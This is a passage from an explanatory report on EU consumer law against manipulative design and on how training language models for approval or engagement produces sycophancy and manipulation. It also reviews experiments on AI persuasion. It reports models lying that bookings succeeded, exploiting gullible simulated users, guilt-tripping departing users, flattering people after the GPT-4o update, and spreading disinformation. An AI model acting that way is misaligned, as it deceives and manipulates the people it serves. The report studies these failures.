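Internal messages mattered in this case because the commission can obtain civil penalties only for violations that a company knew, or should have known, were unlawful. One employee had written that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". Another message called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The complaint also alleged that managers had slowed or reversed changes that would have made enrolment clearer, because the changes reduced sign-ups. A test that measures how much a clearer page reduces sign-ups also roughly measures how many people subscribed because the page was unclear.

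The commission won its first victory a week before the settlement, when the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 subscription law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. He could decide that from the order of the screens, without asking what anyone intended or how many people the design had misled. The specific rule was much easier to apply than the general one.

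If software had chosen the design of these pages, the commission would have found fewer incriminating messages, but it could still have asked for the test results.

### The Digital Fairness Act

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would repeal the 2005 directive, carry over its substance and add new rules for digital markets. The directive predates in-app purchases and the business of selling attention, and a 2024 review found gaps in it. The European Parliament and the member states can still amend or reject the proposal, and neither has taken a position yet, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the Act came into force, which the blog calls short for a law that would make companies redesign so many websites.

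The new law would be a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas each state had to write the directive into its own law. This matters mainly for enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. It could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread cross-border infringements. In cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

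Under the general ban in Article 10, traders may not design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Most of the wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. That would include the company behind a companion chatbot. It is less clear whether a sentence the chatbot composes is part of the interface, though the general clause on unfair practices could apply even if it is not.

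The blacklist would grow to 62 practices. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that ten of them are dark patterns, including creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Stanciuc (2026) adds pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

The Commission could add to the ten by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. At present, changing the blacklist takes a full legislative procedure. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the new power, because the EU treaties do not allow the legislature to delegate the "essential elements" of a law, and a new outright ban might be one.

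The consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but argue that the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, since traders invent new tricks offline as well. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, because the Act would govern all commercial practices towards consumers, including those in high-street shops.

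The proposal also covers several practices at the edge of this subject:

| Subject | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Influencers | Make them label every paid post as an advertisement or commercial collaboration |
| Targeted advertising | Ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows the person is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health records |
| Personalised prices | Ban those likely to harm people the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable |
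| Games | Ban paid loot boxes (purchases with random contents) for minors, and make traders show what in-game currency costs in real money |
| Subscriptions | Require active acceptance before a free trial becomes a paid plan, reminders before renewal and easy online cancellation |
| Evasion | Ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules |

### Continued use and addictive design

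One of the most important changes for trained persuasion is a definition. Sibony and colleagues explain that Article 3(3) would make it binding law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. An authority could then apply the material distortion test to an app that had sold its users nothing, if the app was likely to keep them using it by impairing their ability to make an informed choice. Staying another minute and a half because of a chatbot's "one more thing" would count as a transactional decision. Someone would still have to argue that the impairment was appreciable.

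Article 17 deals with addictive features and covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain interactions with AI. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Companies would have to let users switch off features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Foreseeability is important for a trained system because the company could not avoid this duty merely by showing that nobody had intended the result.

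The off switch has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), asks why the Commission would ban some manipulative designs outright but leave users to protect themselves from other designs. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choice so tedious that people blamed the law.

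The Commission's own work gives her worry some support. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, and one of its complaints was that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. Luguri and Strahilevitz's results also support it. They found that small obstacles had large effects on what people chose, so an off switch three menus down would probably protect very few people.

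However, many people like autoplay, and a default of "off" would inconvenience them every time they installed an app. It is also hard to say which of a chatbot's habits one could switch off, because a tendency to end replies with an intriguing question is not a separate feature with its own code, as autoplay is.

Domínguez de Olazábal adds that a feature covered by Article 17 might also break the general ban in Article 10, and that the text does not make clear whether offering an off switch would be a defence. If it were, a company could keep a manipulative feature on for everyone who never opened the settings. American plaintiffs have brought similar complaints against social media and AI companies under quite different laws.

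The critics disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerable people. Sibony and colleagues welcome Article 5(3) because it recognises that circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But the article refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which sounds like bereavement or serious illness. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them. Ordinary loneliness might well not meet the article's threshold, although it is one of the most common reasons people talk to companion chatbots.

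Others have questioned whether the EU needs new rules at all. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, noted in a joint letter in March that the Commission's internal review board had found the evidence base insufficiently robust. The board gave that opinion in October 2024, about the earlier review of consumer law rather than the finished proposal. In its later impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, which is difficult to estimate when people partly enjoyed that time.

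*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) treats manipulative and addictive designs as a predictable product of businesses that depend on engagement. If this is right, a company forced to drop one design will look for another that has the same effect. Banning designs one at a time would then achieve less than experiments on each design suggest.

### Agents that buy things

Articles 26 and 27 apply to software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as an AI agent that orders groceries. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the consumer would have to choose one of three settings on first use: the agent could ask for confirmation of every contract, ask only in cases the consumer had defined (such as purchases over €50), or buy without asking. Consumers could change the setting at any time, and would keep their normal rights even if they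 had let the agent buy without asking.

Conflicts of interest are an exception. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the setting. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. The law professor Christoph Busch, whose research the Commission's impact assessment cites, considers these two articles the most innovative part of the proposal. According to Dolejš, Busch thinks the disclosure duty should prevent agents from becoming "double agents".

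The rule is quite easy to enforce because it depends on who paid whom. An inspector can find that in the provider's accounts without examining how the agent presented the offer. Article 26 does not apply to financial services. Article 27 would relax some information duties when both the buyer and the seller use automated systems.

These articles would not help with a chatbot that only prolongs a conversation, because it proposes no contract. Confirmation might not protect a shopper either if the agent had learned which descriptions of a product people tend to approve. The shopper would know that the provider earned a commission, but would still be reading a sales pitch that training had refined.

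### Why the EU keeps both a list and a general clause

Like any bright-line ban, a blacklist saves the enforcer from arguing about effects. If a hotel site displays "only two rooms left" when its records list forty, the authority can prove a violation from that alone. Honest traders can also check a page against the list before publishing it. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that existing law often already prohibited dark patterns, but that they kept spreading while regulators had to prove unfairness case by case.

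The fake timers in the 2023 check show that a list of banned tricks does little without inspections. A designer can also pressure people without lying. The message "other people are looking at this hotel" may be true and still hurry people into a booking.

The general clause can cover that message if it materially distorts people's decisions. It can also cover a combination of small features that are each harmless by themselves. The mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment combined a recommended option, an extra click and a loaded sentence, and it more than doubled the sign-up rate.

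However, the clause is slow and expensive to apply. Companies will dispute what counts as a neutral design, because every page must arrange its buttons in some way. Small firms may not know in advance whether a design is legal and, unlike large firms, may not be able to afford years of argument about it.

A clause this broad would also be impractical if every breach required a new investigation. An authority could use the general clause against a new trick, and once a few cases had established what was wrong with it, the Commission could add the trick to the list through a delegated act so that later cases were easy. This works if the trick stays recognisable for long enough. Fake countdown timers have looked much the same for twenty years, but a company that tests a new page every week can replace a trick before the first case reaches a court.

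## How training on approval or engagement produces persuasion

A chatbot's language model writes variations of its responses itself, whereas a company that changes its checkout page every week needs designers to think of the changes. Training then makes the model's successful variations more common. Developers use this method mainly to make models more helpful, and it often works. But it can also teach a model to flatter people or make them feel guilty, if doing so earns a higher score.

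### From a click to a new habit

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training process mathematically. Developers fit a reward model to people's reactions, then train the language model to score higher on the reward model while staying close to its starting point.

The reactions are often choices between two replies. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly assume that each reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of somebody preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

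P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the two replies have equal scores, the chance that reply 1 is chosen is 50%. If reply 1 is a point ahead, the chance is 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. An engagement signal needs no comparison between replies, because the reward model can predict a single event, such as whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, which was one of the signals Nie and colleagues tried at Meta.

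A reward model trained on approval or engagement learns what people chose or did, which may differ from what is true or good for them. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement will raise the score even when the answer is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that, in existing preference data, replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

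In the last step, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the trained model gives replies that the starting model rarely gave. Developers penalize this divergence because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to the ones it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model might drift towards odd replies that the reward model scores too highly.

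The model that does best on this goal has an exact formula:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply. The starting model gives that reply with probability π₀(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y|x). The reward is r(x,y), and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows more change. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so to get the probabilities, we calculate the right-hand side for every possible reply and divide each result by the total, which makes them add up to 1. Real training only approximates this formula.

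Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Their method aims for the same result as training with one. So an inspector who asks a company for its reward model might find that it doesn't have one.

### The guilty goodbye, worked through

Suppose a companion chatbot has two ways of answering a goodbye. At the start, it gives a plain farewell 90% of the time and a guilt-laden one 10% of the time. The reward is the chance that the user stays, which is 0.1 after the plain farewell and 0.4 after the guilt-laden one. With β = 0.1, the formula gives

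plain: 0.9 × exp(0.1/0.1) = 0.9 × 2.72 = 2.45

guilt-laden: 0.1 × exp(0.4/0.1) = 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46

The guilt-laden reply's share is 5.46 / (2.45 + 5.46), or about 69%. The share of users who stay rises from 13% to 31%.

The developer chose to reward staying and picked a value for β, but nobody wrote, named or chose this tactic. The formula has no term for what a reply says, so it would have favoured good jokes in the same way if they had kept people talking.

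The penalty stops training at 69%. If the chatbot always used guilt, the average reward would be 0.40, but the penalty would be 0.23, leaving 0.17. At 69%, the reward is 0.31 and the penalty is 0.10, leaving 0.21. With a much stronger penalty (β = 1), guilt-laden replies would rise only to 13% of the total. With a weaker one (β = 0.05), they would reach 98%.

Companies also retrain their models, and each round can start from the result of the last. If the chatbot originally gave a guilt-laden reply to one goodbye in a thousand, it would give that reply to 2% of goodbyes after one round with β = 0.1, 29% after two and 89% after three. A tester who read a few hundred conversations before the first round might never have seen it.

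Chai's method of sending the highest-scoring of several drafts can have the same effect without changing the language model. In the example, a guilt-laden draft always scores highest if there is one. With 11 drafts, the chance that at least one is guilt-laden is 1 − 0.9¹¹, which is again about 69%.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Training on preferences doesn't have to increase sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process described above.) They considered users who reveal a false belief, and classified replies by whether they endorsed it. Under the formula, the share of replies that endorse the belief changes by

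p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of replies that endorse the belief, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those replies, m₀ is the average among the other replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Sycophancy therefore rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. The same expression works for any habit. In the goodbye example, it comes to 0.09 × (54.6 − 2.7) / 7.9, or 0.59, matching the rise of 59 percentage points from 10% to 69%.

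Because of the exponential, a few replies with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose candid replies all score 0.2, while 19 in 20 flattering replies score 0 and the rest score 1. Candid replies score higher on average (0.2 against 0.05). If half of the model's replies are flattering at the start, training with β at 1 lowers that share to 47%, but training with β at 0.1 raises it to 99%. A developer who checked only the average scores would conclude that the reward model discouraged flattery.

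The factor p(1 − p) is more reassuring, because if the starting model almost never endorses a false belief, p is close to zero and one round of training changes little. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in what it knows is largely protected. That protection is weaker if the company retrains the model repeatedly, as the one-in-a-thousand example shows.

In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and this bias predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall after training. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the goodbye example, subtracting 0.3 from the guilt-laden reply's score would keep that reply at 10%. But the developer must already know about the habit and be able to recognise it, and a law against flattery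 would have the same problem. If the chatbot also used a "one more thing" hook, the penalty on guilt would not reduce it.

### Simulated users, voters and customers

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model small for its time that its developer had already trained to be safe. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They did this over several rounds, each using conversations with the latest version.

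In one set-up, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool's output. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In another set-up, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model began to give harmful replies within a few rounds.

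When the researchers made only 2% of users in the drug conversations easy to exploit, the model learned to single them out. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model still singled them out when the text did not call them gullible.

Neither of two obvious safeguards reliably prevented the harm. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful models.

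Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user, although it often treated manipulating people for their supposed benefit as acceptable. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply, but an investigator who searched it for a plan to harm users would rarely have found one.

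The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users liked, so the study shows what training can do with exploitable feedback but doesn't measure how much real feedback is exploitable. It also provides little evidence about slow manipulation over months, because conversations of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm than very short ones, apparently because training became unstable.

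In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who each commented on the versions and picked one. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice and, in one variant, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for harmful content.

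These are the results for the variant that included comments, as percentages of messages:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
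| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Across both variants, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% in the same task.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they do not always come with greater success. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more popular, with simulated customers preferring them to the untrained model's pitches in 50.5% of contests. Llama's won 55.9%. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to human taste in this case. However, choosing a description is different from buying a product, and trials on people are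 better evidence of how much models change behaviour.

In these results, rewarding a model for winning over an audience tends to produce somewhat more misleading content, but the size of the effect, and occasionally its direction, depends on the model and the task.

### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

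OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it said the new thumbs-up signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Adding a reasonable signal, such as predicted thumbs-up ratings, can make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs-up signal scores them 0.3 and 0.6. If the thumbs-up signal has 10% of the total weight, the candid reply scores higher, 0.57 to 0.51. Once its weight passes 25%, the flattering reply scores higher, even though neither reward model's scores have changed.

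A few expert testers told OpenAI before launch that the model felt slightly off, although none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against good results from user trials and gave more weight to the trials.

This was a serious mistake, but a predictable one when a company trains on approval and then uses approval to check the result. Users who like flattery will reward it both in training and in the trial. The case is good evidence that a preference signal can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. We can't tell from it how large the contribution was, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that separates their effects.

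### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues had a commercial reason to be careful with user signals, since a high engagement score from a reward model doesn't by itself bring users back to a chatbot. Besides the flattery around goodbyes, they found several other ways user reactions could mislead training.

People often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and gave none to a clarifying question, even a useful one. A model trained to earn thumbs-up would therefore learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could predict reactions well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. The reward model also relied too heavily on how satisfied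 the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The developer optimized the twelfth version of the chatbot too far against a reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored this version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the twelfth version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. This version also used many more emojis. The team decided to keep the reward model win rates below 65%, and later versions increased engagement again.

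The team noticed the problem because engagement fell. A manipulative habit that kept people talking would have raised engagement and passed the same test, so the test is not a safeguard against manipulation. Meta's annotators might have objected to an obviously needy reply, but few people ranking replies by how engaging they were would have rejected a bland hook to keep the conversation going.

Keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning does not remove their influence if developers still use them to choose training examples, as Meta did. This pushes the model in the same direction, though less strongly.

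### Whether training explains the companion apps' goodbyes

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative responses to goodbyes in companion apps, but left open whether they came from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning.

The chats were short, so the manipulation didn't depend on a long relationship. The rates were 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.ai, all between those of PolyBuzz and Chai. Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot and 20% pressed the user to answer a question. Only 16% offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie or "one more thing". In 13%, the chatbot acted as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

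Besides fiction in the training data, the people who wrote the characters are another possible source of the manipulative replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been written to be possessive. Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, shows that a companion can say goodbye politely. But it differs from the others in many ways, including that it is a wellness service, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

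Training could produce such a tactic, because goodbyes are common enough to learn from. People said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish. The rate was over 50% in the longest conversations.

Strong training for engagement, however, would produce a different mix of tactics. Suppose a chatbot starts with 90% neutral farewells, 5% needy pleas and 5% "one more thing" hooks, and its developer rewards the number of further messages, with β = 1. Using the averages from the experiment on real people (0.23, 0.93 and 3.6 messages, respectively), the formula gives 37% neutral farewells, 4% pleas and 59% hooks. Pleas become slightly rarer even though they draw more messages than neutral farewells, because hooks draw far more than either.

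In the apps, guilt and neediness were far more common than hooks. This is weak evidence that something other than training for engagement produced much of the behaviour. It is weak because people who have used a companion for months may respond to pleas more than strangers in an experiment do, and the apps' training may have rewarded something else, such as return visits.

A habit can also become more common during training even if the reward model doesn't give it higher scores. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text their reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Clingy replies could spread the same way if earlier messages were already clingy.

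A company could quite easily find out whether training on engagement makes its own product more manipulative. It would test the model from before and after that training with the same characters and the same goodbyes, and count each version's manipulative replies. None of the five companies appears to have published such a comparison.

### The case for preference training

People usually approve of a reply because it is useful, so it would be wrong to conclude that rewarding approval mostly teaches manipulation. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training on preferences also helps a model choose among the things it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to recognise it without repeating it half the time, and human judgements can be used to teach this.

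More time spent with a chatbot is not in itself evidence of manipulation. Meta openly trained its social chatbots to be engaging, but they also improved in ways that users would probably welcome. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Over the whole project, unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5%, and preachy replies became less common. Some of the growth in engagement came from letting the chatbot make pictures.

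Developers also correct for known problems. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta's team compared the style of winning and losing replies to catch habits such as overusing emojis before training could exaggerate them. These measures should help with habits developers have already noticed, but they are less likely to catch a habit that looks harmless or appears only with a few users.

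The GPT-4o update, Meta's chatbots and the companion apps in the audit all date from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor guides to how manipulative a current model is. Developers may have reduced the problem considerably since then, and anyone who wants to regulate a recent model should test it first. A useful test would compare the model with its predecessors on the same conversations. It would also include simulated users who are lonely, gullible or dependent on the chatbot, because the average result for ordinary users could improve from one version to the next while the model treated the most vulnerable 2% worse.

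## How far AI systems have been shown to change minds and behaviour

Tests with simulated users can show which tactics a model tries, but only experiments on people can show whether those tactics work. In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade, so the results are better evidence of what AI persuasion can do than of what it does in everyday use.

### Changes in stated opinion

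In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate it again. A control group discusses something unrelated with a chatbot. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on the scale.

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led three of the largest studies of AI persuasion. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by roughly 10 points, compared with 7 for a single written message from the same model, a 41% larger effect. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

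The researchers also trained some models to persuade. One method resembled Chai's, except that the reward model picked the draft most likely to change the person's mind. Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. This experiment is the closest of these to trained persuasion, although the training rewarded changes of opinion directly rather than approval or engagement.

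The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive chatbots shared many facts, but the most information-dense ones also made the most inaccurate claims, the science journalist Sarah Kuta reports. A model that has to keep producing facts may run short of true ones, and rewarding it for changing minds does not discourage it from making some up.

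Other researchers have compared chatbots with political advertising. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, around four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven leading models, tested on 19,145 people, outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

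*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against the toughest human opponents so far. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Another group was the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers. All of them argued by text about British policies, usually for about 15 minutes.

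| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

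The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

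Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

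Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that chatbots persuade mainly through facts, or apparent facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied facts and counterarguments but had not been instructed to persuade reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. A chatbot that tried to persuade without using facts reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

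AI models can also persuade people with false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief.

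If listeners cannot tell which claims in these conversations are false, some of the persuasion works by deceiving them with false statements, even though the conversations look like open argument and nothing about the attempt to persuade is hidden.

### Changes in behaviour

A change in someone's rating may not lead them to do anything. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required people to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral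 topic.

The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. A mixture of all the strategies produced the largest increase, 23.7 points. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

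Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They compared only 15 combinations of model and method in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The result is still a good reason not to judge an AI system's influence by opinion surveys alone.

The study with the debaters also tested persuasion with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, so having to type may have put them at a disadvantage.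 About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Most of these researchers measured how much people changed, but not whether the model had persuaded them fairly. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious investment funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

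The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund. For one group, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. For another, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group had no chatbot and read cards slanted in the same way, which made the comparison demanding because the model had to do better than one-sided written arguments.

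| Subject | Beliefs or preferences | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model beat the cards | More people were willing to sign a petition; no detectable difference in donations |
| Finance | Both versions beat the cards | More people staked bonus money on their chosen investments; no detectable difference in requests for an adviser |
| Health | The manipulative version reversed more preferences; the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones | No detectable difference |

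In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they had not. The model was no better at changing people's views on policy when asked to use these tactics. It did better on only two measures, one in finance and one in health.

Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while disparaging other people was associated with more. The guilt may have put people off, as the needy plea did in the experiment on goodbyes. It is also possible that the model used guilt when someone was already resisting, and a correlation is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

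The figures for tactics are rough because another language model did the counting. Its results matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Results also varied by country, with Indian participants responding significantly differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its model only in Britain would therefore learn little about its effect in India.

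### Eight weeks of covert argument

A conversation in a paid experiment is unusual because the participant has agreed to discuss the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips its arguments into everyday conversations.

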